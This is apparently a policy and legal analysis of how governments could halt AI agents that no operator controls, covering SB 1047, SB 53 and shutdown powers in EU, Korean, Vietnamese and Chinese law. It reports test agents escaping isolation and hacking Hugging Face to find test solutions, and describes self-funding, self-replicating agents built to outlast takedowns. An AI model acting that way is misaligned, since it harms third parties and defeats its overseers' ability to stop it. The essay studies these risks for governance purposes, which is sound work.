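# Government authority to halt AI systems that no operator controls

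## AI agents that nobody controls, and what keeps them running

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks using tools, such as by writing and running code, browsing the web, logging into accounts and making payments. Most agents have an operator, the person or organization that runs the system and can direct or stop it. A government that wants to halt an AI system usually tells the operator to do so. If the operator refuses, a court can impose fines and, in many countries, prison sentences.

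An order to stop an AI system works only if somebody can receive it and carry it out. Some operators are anonymous or dead, and some are companies that no longer exist. Others can be reached and are willing to stop the system, but cannot find every copy of it. An ownerless agent is an AI agent that keeps running although no identifiable person or organization controls it. Congress has not enacted a federal regime for stopping AI systems, as *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains, so US officials who wanted to halt an ownerless agent today would have to use powers written for other purposes, such as dealing with fraud, smuggling and national emergencies.

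Writers on AI policy often call this situation a loss of control, but they define the term differently. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026, an expert assessment that many governments support, reserves it for general-purpose AI systems that "operate outside of anyone's control" where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, treats these two cases separately. If regaining control is extremely costly, a government needs a plan to contain the system, remove the threat and recover. If it is impossible, no response plan helps, and only work done beforehand is useful. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives proposed in July 2026, has a much looser test: a model carries out a risky action that its developer did not intend, as Rozen (2026) reported in *AI ‘kill switch’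 bill floated by US House lawmakers*. An agent that takes one dangerous step and then halts on its developer's command would meet that test but fall far short of the report's definition. The report's definition is more useful for ownerless agents because it identifies the situations where telling the operator to stop is not enough.

### Four cases

An agent is easiest for a government to halt when its operator can stop it but refuses, because the government need only make the operator comply. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could cut off access but had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It objected publicly but complied, Perez recounts, and by 1 July it had restored access worldwide.

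An operator who has lost control of an agent cannot switch it off. The government knows whom to contact, but ordering a company to stop the agent is useless if it is already trying to. The government can still help by requiring the operator to hand over logs, name the accounts the agent uses, cancel the agent's passwords, or provide a copy of the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that investigators can recognize other copies.

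Some AI agents have no operator at all. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, describes three ways this can happen to an agent that runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain. The owner dies, loses the secret keys, or was an online collective whose members drifted away. The ledger doesn't record the change, and the agent's wallet keeps paying its bills. The agent halts only when the wallet is empty, and anyone can then restart it by adding money. In one fictional scene, a family has a death certificate, a will and a court order, but no address at which to serve them. The legal difficulty is real, because heirs may own the wallet on paper but can't use it without the key.

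In the remaining case the deployer is alive and known, and may regret deploying the agent, but set it up so that nobody holds its credentials. The usual means is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or change. The agent generates its own passwords there and never releases them. *Setting your pet rock free*, from the AI company Nous Research, describes a social-media agent that the company's engineers and their partners set up this way. Only the agent could log in to its account on X, formerly Twitter. The engineers had, however, designed the system to reveal the passwords after seven days. They also pointed out that they could "simply pull the power plug on the single machine" that ran the agent.

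That last detail matters to anyone drafting an order. If a court had ordered these engineers on the second day to log in and delete a post, they could not have complied, but if it had ordered them to unplug the machine, they could have shut the agent off within minutes. If the same sealed agent ran on many machines belonging to strangers, there would be no single machine to unplug, and making the deployer pay for the damage would not bring the court any closer to halting the agent.

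### The July 2026 incident

An agent can move from one of these cases to another without changing itself, because the cases depend partly on who knows what. The clearest example so far comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In July 2026 it was testing how good its models were at hacking, with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation from the internet and from each other, but they got out. According to OpenAI's 21 July statement (OpenAI 2026), the models inferred that Hugging Face, which runs a leading site for sharing AI models and datasets, might hold solutions to the test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its infrastructure. Perez summarizes later investigations, which found about 1,200 agents, 700 of which joined the attack.

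Hugging Face noticed the attack, removed the intruders, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and told the police. It could tell that an autonomous system had carried out the attack, but not whose system it was. On 16 July, the company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), "We do not know which model powered the attacker's agents". It could not tell whether the attacker had misused a commercial model or was running an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

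The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a worried customer asking whether the intruder had touched its data. On 19 July odd behaviour in a test set off an alarm inside OpenAI. On 20 July its staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face's own investigation also turned up OpenAI's server name. OpenAI's later technical report gives this sequence in detail.

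For about a week, nobody knew that the operator was a famous American company with every reason to cooperate, not even the company itself. An official who wanted to stop the agents on 15 July would have had no one to send an order to. The operator was identified only when it looked into its own systems and the two companies compared their findings. An operator with something to hide would have had no reason to do that, and one who had died could not have.

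Hugging Face's defence ended the attack on its systems but left the agents running. On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's test environment were still gaining new access to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the model family chiefly responsible, then found and shut down one more version on 29 July. A full stop took this long even though OpenAI had complete access to its own machines, outside experts and a strong motive. Perez argues more generally that control over agents is split among many actors, so stopping activity in one place may leave it going elsewhere.

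By the strict definition this was hardly a loss of control, since OpenAI regained control within days at a cost it could bear. The agents also still had an owner. They had used some outside accounts and services, but OpenAI paid for the chips that ran the models and could turn them off once it understood what was happening. An agent that paid for its own computing power would be a harder problem.

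Government played little part in these events. The June withdrawal rested on export-control law, and the July defence on a private company's security staff. Perez also analysed 1,213 of about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of them. Where a stop was possible in principle, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means, while the gap for informational and economic harms was mostly legal. Two language models coded the incidents, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the contrast suggests that a new legal power would not be enough by itself.

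### How close real agents come to supporting themselves

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful definition of an agent that supports itself. It defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that can obtain and spend the resources it needs to keep operating, and can plan and act through digital interfaces, without continuing human involvement. Such an agent works without real-time oversight, funds itself without depending on a fixed sponsor, can move or copy itself between computers so that no single actor can easily shut it down, and changes its methods when conditions change.

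Qu and colleagues arrange the road to such an agent in four levels, each with its own weak point. At level 1 a human sponsor pays for everything, and ending the process or cancelling the agent's credentials stops it. A level 2 agent breaks even. Its expected revenue over some period, E[R], covers its operating costs:

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

Inference is the cost of running the model, and retries are the cost of failed attempts. Such an agent may have a lot of money, but it runs on one host or depends on one account, so one order to the right company is enough to stop it. At level 3, the agent can start copies of itself on new machines. It survives when it starts copies faster than others take them down, which Qu and colleagues write as λ(spawn) > λ(takedown). If it adds two copies a day and the authorities remove one, the number of copies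 grows even though every order succeeds. A level 4 agent can also rewrite its own tools and tactics as platforms block it.

Qu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has built a level 4 agent, largely because agents do not yet earn money reliably over long periods. Their evidence on earnings dates from 2025, so it probably understates what current agents can do. They also point out that an agent does not need to be good at work in general, since one narrow line of business that covers its costs is enough.

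The best-documented attempt is Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and the team of Phala Network, a marketplace for sealed computing, launched in December 2024. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, followed it for four months, collecting 17,214 posts by the original agent, tracing its transactions and interviewing the developers. Each agent had its own cryptocurrency wallet and X account. At birth it issued a "meme coin", a token whose price depends on little besides attention, and used the proceeds to pay for its computing. An agent whose token reached a total valuation of $500,000 could produce offspring with slightly altered settings. An agent that missed the target within a set time, 14 days for example, was to destroy itself. The original agent had two children, and the next three generations had six, four and one agents. When Hu and Rong checked on 18 May 2025, only the original was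 still alive, with $114,072 in its wallet.

This is good evidence that software can hold money and cover its own running costs, but much weaker evidence that it can survive opposition. The income came from speculators in a brief craze, and trading bots that bought up each new token wiped out an entire early generation of agents before the developers rewrote the launch rules. The developers also kept a kill switch. Although the agents were protected from their developers' interference in one respect, they otherwise depended on half a dozen companies. X could suspend their accounts at any time, and according to Hu and Rong, a domain registrar or token exchange could also have ended the experiment on its own.

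The ability to copy themselves would change this picture more than any other ability agents could gain. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the separate skills an agent would need to copy itself across the internet. Several were improving, though only in simplified test conditions, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Success rates on its tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI judged at the time that models would probably fail in the real world, and it had no evidence of models trying this spontaneously. In a May 2026 test of hacking and copying, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), one family of models improved from 6% to 81% within a year. AISI's assessment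 predates both that result and the July incident, so it would be unwise to rely on it now.

### What an agent needs, and who supplies it

Even a very capable agent is a program running on somebody's machine. It needs computers, model weights, credentials, a network connection, money and electricity. When the operator is out of reach, a government can still serve orders on the people who supply these.

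| What the agent needs | Who supplies it | What happens if the supplier stops |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | Compute providers, meaning businesses that rent out machines; private owners who rent theirs through decentralized markets | Copies on those machines halt and copies elsewhere go on |
| Model weights | The developer that trained the model and the websites that distribute it | An agent that uses a company's hosted model loses it at once; an agent with its own copy of an open-weight model notices nothing |
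| Credentials | Email services, social networks, cloud companies and other platforms; the agent itself makes the keys to its wallet | A platform can close an account, but nobody can cancel a wallet key |
| Network | Internet providers, data-centre carriers, domain-name registrars | The program may run on, cut off from its victims, its funds and its other copies |
| Money | Customers, speculators or victims; exchanges; the issuers of stablecoins, which are tokens meant to hold the value of a currency | The agent runs until its prepaid rent ends |
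| Electricity | Power companies and the owners of the building | Everything on the site goes dark, including other customers' work |

Gruetzemacher's list of what an AI system depends on includes factories and robots because it covers what a system would need to function worldwide. An agent that commits fraud from rented machines does not need its own factories or robots, because other people make and maintain the machines.

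Model weights differ from the other items in the table because an agent needs to obtain them only once. The other needs are continuing, so the agent is affected as soon as a supplier stops providing one of them. Once an agent has its own copy of an open-weight model, it can keep running even if the developer deletes the original and goes out of business. An order to the developer of an open-weight model therefore does little about an agent that is already running, although it may keep other people from starting new ones.

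Most stablecoins come from companies that can freeze the tokens at a given address, which could cut off an agent's funds even though nobody can revoke its wallet key. Hu and Fangting expect control of ownerless agents to shift to points like this, where ordinary businesses can refuse to deal with an agent even if nobody can switch it off.

However, suppliers can cut off only customers they can identify. Hu and Long (2026), in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, note that sellers already offer computing and the use of open-weight models for cryptocurrency, without an account. Such a seller may not know that its customer is a program. It cannot act on an order to "stop serving the agent" unless the authorities also give it a machine, an address or a payment that it can match against its records.

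### Orders to people, proceedings against things, and direct action

A state can try to stop an AI agent in three ways. The most familiar is a proceeding in personam ("against the person"), in which a judge or an official orders a named person, such as the operator or a supplier, to do something or stop doing something. The state touches no machine itself, so this works only if the person exists, is within the state's reach and is able to comply. Companies count as persons for this purpose but AI agents do not, so nobody can serve an order on the agent.

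An in rem proceeding is a case against a thing, so it can go ahead without a person as defendant. For example, a court can arrest a ship in port over an unpaid debt, give public notice so that anyone with a claim can come forward, and decide what happens to the ship and who has rights in it, even if no owner appears. For an AI agent, the thing might be a server, a domain name or a balance of tokens. The court needs the thing, or some means of controlling it, within its territory. It gains power over only that thing, so seizing one server does not affect a copy of the agent on another. Whether a court could treat the running software itself as the thing is much less settled.

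In direct action, officials stop the AI system themselves. Police can seize the server it runs on, or government technicians can disable the machine remotely. This is useful when the operator is missing and the supplier is hostile, because nobody outside the government has to obey an order. Officials still need legal authority, commonly a judge's warrant, and they need to know where the machine is. If it is in another country, they also need that country's consent or must be willing to act without it.

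Authorities often combine these routes in one operation. For example, a warrant may let the police seize a server while an order requires the cloud company to let them in and hand over its customer records.

### An example agent

A hypothetical agent uses an open-weight model and has its own copy of the weights. An unknown person set it up to earn money online and then disappeared, and nobody else has the keys. The agent has since begun to commit fraud. It rents eight GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for AI models, at an assumed price of $2 an hour each, or $384 a day in total. It rents some from a US cloud company and the rest through a decentralized market from owners in three countries. It pays in stablecoins and has $11,520 in reserve, enough for 30 days.

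The agent doesn't need to be wealthy. The surviving Spore.fun agent had about ten times this reserve in its wallet. The reserve lasts 30 days if the fraud brings in nothing more. If the fraud brings in $100 a day, the reserve shrinks by $284 a day and lasts about 40 days. At $384 a day, the agent breaks even and the reserve never runs out.

Removing only some of an agent's chips can let it run for longer. Suppose an order removes four of the eight chips and the agent can still work, more slowly, on the other four. Its rent falls to $192 a day, and a reserve that would have lasted 30 days now lasts 60. Freezing the agent's tokens instead leaves all eight chips running for as long as the agent has already paid. Then the landlords in all the countries involved stop getting rent at roughly the same time, unless new money reaches the agent first. These figures leave out the tools, transaction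 fees and failed attempts that Qu and colleagues count among an agent's costs, so a real agent with the same reserve would run out somewhat sooner.

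## California's full-shutdown requirement and its removal

In August 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required the largest AI developers to be able to shut down their own models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, and the law on advanced AI that he signed in 2025 has no such requirement. Legislators rewrote SB 1047's definition of a shutdown several times, and the final version covered only models under the developer's control. Such a shutdown could have stopped an agent that no operator controlled if it depended on a model hosted by the developer, but not if it had its own copy of the weights.

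### What the final bill required

SB 1047 applied only to "covered models", which the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined as models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data) produced a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation counts but not the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation. As of June 2024, training the most advanced models had taken roughly a tenth of the 10^26 threshold, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

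The "developer" was the person or company that did this training. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide from the bill's supporters, notes that anyone who fine-tuned a covered model for less than $10 million had no duties under the bill.

A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of all covered models and "covered model derivatives" "controlled by a developer". Derivatives included exact copies and copies combined with other software. An AI agent is a model combined with other software, so an agent built on a covered model would normally have counted as a derivative.

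Before it began to train a model, the developer had to be able to carry out a full shutdown "promptly". This timing makes sense because a model can do damage before any customer uses it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came out of OpenAI's internal tests, so a duty that began only at public release might not have covered them. During a shutdown, the developer also had to consider whether stopping the model would disrupt critical infrastructure.

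The bill left each developer to decide when it would carry out a full shutdown. The developer had to describe those conditions in detail in a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, show the full version to the state Attorney General on request, and follow the protocol. A developer that failed to shut down when its protocol required it would have broken the law, but it would have been much harder to fault if its conditions were vague or very hard to meet, even with the annual outside audits required from 2026. No official could simply order a shutdown, whereas the federal AI Kill Switch Act would create that kind of power.

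Developers also had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. Incidents included the escape of model weights and a model acting without a user's request, but only if the event clearly raised the risk of a "critical harm". Critical harms were mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or from crimes by a lightly supervised model, and harms of similar severity.

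### How the definition narrowed

The California Legislature's draft of 16 April 2024 defined a full shutdown far more broadly. It covered all copies and derivatives on every computer in the "custody, control, or possession of a person", which could mean any individual or private organization. Read literally, the draft required a developer to be able to stop copies on strangers' machines, although a court might have read "person" to mean only the developer. Nobody can stop those copies once the weights are public, so the only sure way to comply would have been never to release them. The April draft was the only version that plainly covered an ownerless agent's private copy, but it provided no way to stop one.

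By 5 June the California Legislature had replaced "a person" with the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. It had also exempted models obtained under licences that were neither discretionary nor individually negotiated, as is standard for most open-weight models. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, still objected that the exemption was hard to interpret and too narrow.

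The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then proposed the three-part definition that the final bill used, except that it covered derivatives only if they were "controlled by a developer" and put no such limit on "a covered model" itself. The committee explained that a developer could now build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model, instead of into the model. The last amendments added "controlled by a developer" to the covered model as well (Brookings, *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, 2024). Brookings also states that earlier versions had unambiguously required developer control, which fits the 5 June draft but not the April one.

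The final bill did not define "controlled". A developer clearly controls a model on its own servers and presumably controls one on rented servers, which earlier drafts had expressly covered. It is less clear whether a developer controls a copy that a business customer hosts under contract, because the developer may have a legal right to end the customer's use but no technical means to do so. The shutdown duty did not cover released weights held by others, as the supporters' summary confirms.

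The full-shutdown requirement would probably not have covered a model that copied its own weights to an outside machine, because it applied only while the developer still controlled the model. The bill would still have required the developer to protect the weights beforehand and to report the escape if it raised the risk of a critical harm.

### Duties on computing clusters and the Attorney General's powers

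SB 1047 had a separate rule for the operators of very large computing clusters. A cluster counted if it could perform at least 10^20 operations per second, had fast data-centre connections, and could train AI. The rule concerned only customers on the scale of a major AI developer, those using enough computing power to train a covered model. The operator had to record each such customer's identity and payment method, including any cryptocurrency wallet address. It also had to ask whether the customer meant to train a covered model, keep the IP addresses the customer logged in from, and store its records for seven years.

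The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down any resources that such a customer was using "to train or operate models". This is the part of the bill best suited to an ownerless agent, because a cluster operator can cut off a machine without knowing who rents it, even if the customer gave a false name or has died.

However, the bill did not specify when the operator had to use this ability. An earlier version had called for a shutdown capability "in the event of an emergency", but the committee's amendments removed those words. The same amendments changed what customers were asked, from whether they intended to deploy a covered model to whether they intended to train one. Both changes made the rule less relevant to an agent that is already running. The penalty for a cluster operator was at most $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a limit of $10 million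 for related violations.

The Attorney General could sue over any violation and ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. Civil penalties for developers, up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute and 30% for repeat violations, required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill listed injunctions as a separate remedy without that condition. Its text is therefore broader than Brookings' description of the final bill, which said lawsuits were allowed only when critical harm was imminent or had already occurred.

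The committee's June version had gone further, listing a court order for a full shutdown and the deletion of a model's weights among the remedies. It would also have required a state body to issue guidance on which AI events might amount to a state of emergency and what the Governor could order in response. The final bill included none of these provisions. A judge could still grant any relief "that the court deems appropriate", which might have allowed a shutdown order against a developer, but the Attorney General would have had to argue that it did.

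### Whether the bill would have reached the example agent

The example agent in the previous section runs its own copy of an open-weight model on eight rented GPUs. If that model cost less than $100 million to train, SB 1047 would not have applied to it. If it cost more, the agent's copy would probably have counted as a derivative, but the model's developer would have had no duty to be able to stop that copy because the developer did not control it. The unknown person who set up the agent would not have counted as a developer, because they had not trained a model.

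The cluster rule would not have covered the agent. The private owners who rent out some of its chips would not have counted as cluster operators, because a cluster would need about 100,000 chips to qualify, at roughly 10^15 operations per second per chip. The US cloud company might own a cluster that size, but the agent's use of it would be far too small to trigger the rule. At $384 a day, the agent would need about 713 years to spend $100 million on computing.

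An injunction requires a violation of the law, and nobody here would have committed one. The developer and the cloud company had no duty concerning this agent, and the bill did not cover the person who launched it. A fraud that brings in a few hundred dollars a day falls far short of a critical harm, so it would have been very hard to argue that the developer had acted unreasonably in releasing the model.

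A full shutdown would immediately stop an agent that has no weights of its own and instead pays to use a covered model on the developer's servers, but it would also end every other customer's use of the model. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 likewise ended its customers' use of them. If the developer could identify the agent's account, closing it would be a far better remedy, and developers can close accounts without any shutdown law.

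### Objections and replies

Supporters of open-weight AI attacked the shutdown requirement more than any other part of the bill. Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford, argued that it would in effect kill open-source AI, because developers cannot control a model after releasing it. The Chamber of Commerce made a similar complaint and added that liability should fall on the user who intends harm.

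This objection was right about the April draft. By the time Li made it, the June amendments had limited the shutdown duty to derivatives under the developer's control, and derivatives included unmodified copies. Brookings nonetheless declined to call the claim a plain misrepresentation, because the words "a covered model" still had no such limit. The August amendments removed the ambiguity. Brookings acknowledged that a narrower worry remained. Skilled people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might have found it careless to release a dangerous model without restrictions. That risk came from the bill's duty of reasonable care, and Brookings thought ordinary negligence law might already impose a similar duty.

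The phrase "kill switch" made the requirement sound like a device inside each model that somebody could trigger from outside. To reassure open-source users, the committee's analysis stated that the models they downloaded would contain no "immutable kill switch". The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) more fairly described it as a requirement that companies be able to turn off models they directly control. Most companies that host their own models can already do this by stopping the servers. The bill would mostly have added preparation, by requiring developers to plan for a shutdown before training and write down when they would carry one out.

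Feasibility was a more serious problem than the name. The Chamber of Commerce complained that an earlier draft put developers in a "catch-22" because they had to judge a model's dangers before training it to qualify for an exemption, but could not judge them without training it. The committee agreed and removed the exemption. The shutdown duty did not have quite this problem, because it requires a developer to know where its model is running rather than predict how dangerous it will be. The bill's supporters also stressed that it prescribed no particular shutdown method.

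Even a company with full control can initially miss a running copy of a model, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. It is unclear whether a court would have found that OpenAI's shutdown was prompt. A useful duty would probably have to make developers track every running copy, which SB 1047 did not explicitly require.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) did not mention the shutdown requirement. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by cost and computing power instead of by risk. He warned that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, so a large model would face strict standards even for basic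 tasks.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and thought a California-only approach might well be justified. He wanted any such approach to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

The criticism about small models applies strongly to ownerless agents, because an agent can commit fraud with a cheap model and the state agency had no power to lower the $100 million threshold. Newsom's preferred approach also has a weakness here, because rules based on how people use a system mostly put duties on whoever deploys it, and an ownerless agent has nobody in that position.

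### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, which reported in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on the group's recommendations and relied mainly on disclosure. In July the same Assembly committee proposed adding a much weaker form of the shutdown requirement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains that a large developer would have had to publish its plan for responding to serious incidents, including whether it could promptly shut down the copies it owned and controlled. A developer that could not do this would only have had to say so. The committee excluded open-weight models because they "cannot be fully shut down under any circumstance".

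Even the shutdown disclosure clause does not appear to have survived. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists further amendments on 2 and 5 September, shortly before the Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8. According to the official digests on CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), legislators dropped mandatory outside audits and replaced the detailed safety protocol, which would have included the shutdown disclosure, with a more general "frontier AI framework". The digest of the enacted law does not mention shutdown. Nor does a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which lists four main duties: publishing a framework, posting a report before releasing a new model, sending risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and reporting critical safety incidents.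 *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, by the law firm Steptoe, contrasts the law with earlier proposals that included a "kill switch" and audits.

SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after his veto, could still help officials learn about a runaway system. Both developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents, so officials could hear of one before a company recognizes the model as its own. But the bill's digest describes only civil penalties for violations, not a power to stop a model. If the Office of Emergency Services learned of an ownerless agent, it might have to rely on other laws to halt it.

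New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, also does not require developers to be able to shut down their models. The California committee compared it with SB 53 in July 2025, after the New York legislature had passed it. Both bills required large developers to write safety protocols and report critical incidents, within 72 hours under the RAISE Act and 15 days under the California draft. The committee also listed independent audits among the RAISE Act's provisions, along with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators, so not all of these details match the current law.

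## AI laws and bills that let an authority order a shutdown

SB 1047 would have left each developer to decide when to shut a model down. A few laws outside the United States already give that decision to public officials, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give it to US federal officials. The order nearly always goes to a company that made, sold or runs the system, so for ownerless agents, the first thing to check in each law is who has to obey the order.

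### How few laws contain such a power

Perez looked for provisions on stopping AI in forty documents whose main purpose was to govern AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own safety policies. Perez counted a provision as binding if it let a public authority order a halt, required a private party to carry one out, or required the maker to build in the ability to halt. Seven of the forty documents had a binding provision: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

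Under the Californian labelling law, if a licensee alters an AI system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-made, the company that licensed it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, but the system keeps running for everyone else. The other six instruments, from four jurisdictions, let an authority order something to stop, but often that is a service or a sale. Only the EU act, the older of the two Korean acts and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a system in operation. No instrument in force covers the servers, chips or power supply that an ownerless agent needs to run.

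Perez acknowledges that the list is probably incomplete, and the Chinese and Vietnamese texts are unofficial translations. The survey also leaves out general laws, such as vehicle codes that let a regulator take a driverless car off the road. The figure of seven out of forty therefore reflects only the progress of AI-specific law and understates what governments can do with older powers.

### What has stopped harmful AI so far

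Perez's incident study found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of cases. The data came from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, as it stood in May 2026. Perez used 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop the coding rules. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then independently coded the other 1,400, recording whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop had been possible. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, which left 1,213.

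The system was stopped in 241 of the incidents: 76 by a company's own decision, 58 by an agency or executive order, 41 by a court order, 34 by a platform or cloud provider's cut-off, and 32 by an automatic technical cut-off. Agency, executive and court orders account for 99 stops, or 41% of all stops and 8% of all incidents.

The 80% figure depends partly on what counts as a stop. A patch, an apology or a withdrawal after the harm was complete did not count. One unstopped incident was a fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, and no official could have issued an order in the seconds before it. But an order might have made a difference in the 340 unstopped incidents in which somebody had the means to stop the system and did not use them.

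In another 632 incidents, a stop was possible but nobody had put it in place. Perez judged that legal authority was missing in 506 of these and technology in 126. That split depends heavily on a rule that coded deepfakes and other AI-made content on platforms as a legal gap. Claude cited the rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Perez concedes that a reader who thinks platforms lack a reliable technical filter for such content would count many of those cases as missing technology instead.

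For agentic systems the result reversed, with 30 technical gaps against 5 legal ones. Of those 30, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and only 6 involved software agents, so the study provides little evidence about programs that move between rented servers. It therefore doesn't show that a new power to halt AI agents would be pointless until engineers build better ways to stop them.

The coding was unreliable in places. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop was possible in only 60%. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five. Where no other rule settled a disagreement, Perez resolved it against the article's thesis. Resolving those cases the other way would raise the share of unstopped incidents to about 86%. A bigger concern is that the database contains only reported incidents,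 and harms that someone quietly averted are rarely reported.

### Shutdown powers in force

The EU AI Act gives most of its powers to national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that take unsafe products off sale. Under Article 79, an authority that finds that a system presents a risk and breaks the act must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the operator does not, the authority must itself prohibit, restrict, withdraw or recall the system. The act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system already in use, so a recall could shut a system down. Article 81 extends a justified national measure to every member state. Article 80 covers systems that their providers have classed as not high-risk, Article 82 covers systems that comply with the act but are still dangerous, and Article 83 covers missing paperwork.

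"Operator" has a wider meaning in the EU act than in everyday use, and includes importers and distributors as well as the provider and deployer. An authority that cannot find whoever launched an agent may therefore still find a company that supplied the software, though a distributor can do little except stop distributing it. If nobody responds, the authority's own measures under Article 79 concern whether the system may be on the national market or in service there. None of these articles mentions the company whose server the system runs on.

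The European Commission has a separate power over general-purpose models. Article 93 lets it "request" that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The request is in effect an order, since a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act also requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar, but only the overseer assigned by the deployer may press it, not a public authority.

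Korea's law comes closest to an emergency shutdown power. Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency ask a developer, user or provider to activate an emergency shutdown when this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless there is good cause not to. But the minister for science may only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so a recipient might answer that it has none, which may well be good cause. Perez also doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government with no dedicated body behind it. Korea's newer AI act adds a power to order that a violation stop, but only after an investigation.

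Article 12 of Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, applies after a serious incident. Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, while deployers and users must report the incident and help. State agencies may also require suspension or recall "when necessary", without waiting for the company to fail to act. The article doesn't specify who must carry out the agencies' order, which hardly matters when the provider is identifiable but means that an agency dealing with an ownerless agent would have to find someone to instruct.

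China's powers grew out of its control of online information. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct violations or if the circumstances are serious. The 2026 measures on human-like chatbots require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the records. Regulators can order a provider that refuses corrections to stop altogether, and app stores must delist offending apps. For services from outside mainland China, the 2023 measures let the internet regulator have other state bodies take technical measures, which requires no cooperation from the provider. Perez finds this unusual among the instruments. It would help against an ownerless agent that reaches Chinese users from abroad, although the agent itself would keep running.

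| Power | Who gives the order | Who must obey | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Articles 79 to 83 | National market surveillance authority | The provider, deployer, importer or distributor | The authority finds a risk or a breach |
| EU, Article 93 | European Commission | The provider of a general-purpose model | The Commission finds the measure necessary |
| Korea, Article 60 | Head of any central government agency | The developer, user or service provider | Imminent harm to life or body |
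| Vietnam, Article 12 | Competent state agency | Not named; in practice the developer or provider | A serious incident |
| China, 2023 and 2026 measures | Internet regulator and other departments | The service provider | Refusal to correct, or serious circumstances |

Most triggers in these laws require a breach of the rules or leave the company to judge its own system. Perez found only two that depend on an official's judgment of danger, Korea's and a transitional rule in Vietnam for systems already running when the law took effect. Only this kind of trigger is likely to work on an ownerless agent, because there is no company to notice a problem and report it. But even this kind may not cover the harm an agent causes. Korea's Article 60 would not apply to the example agent, which takes people's money but threatens nobody's life.

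### The AI Kill Switch Act, step by step

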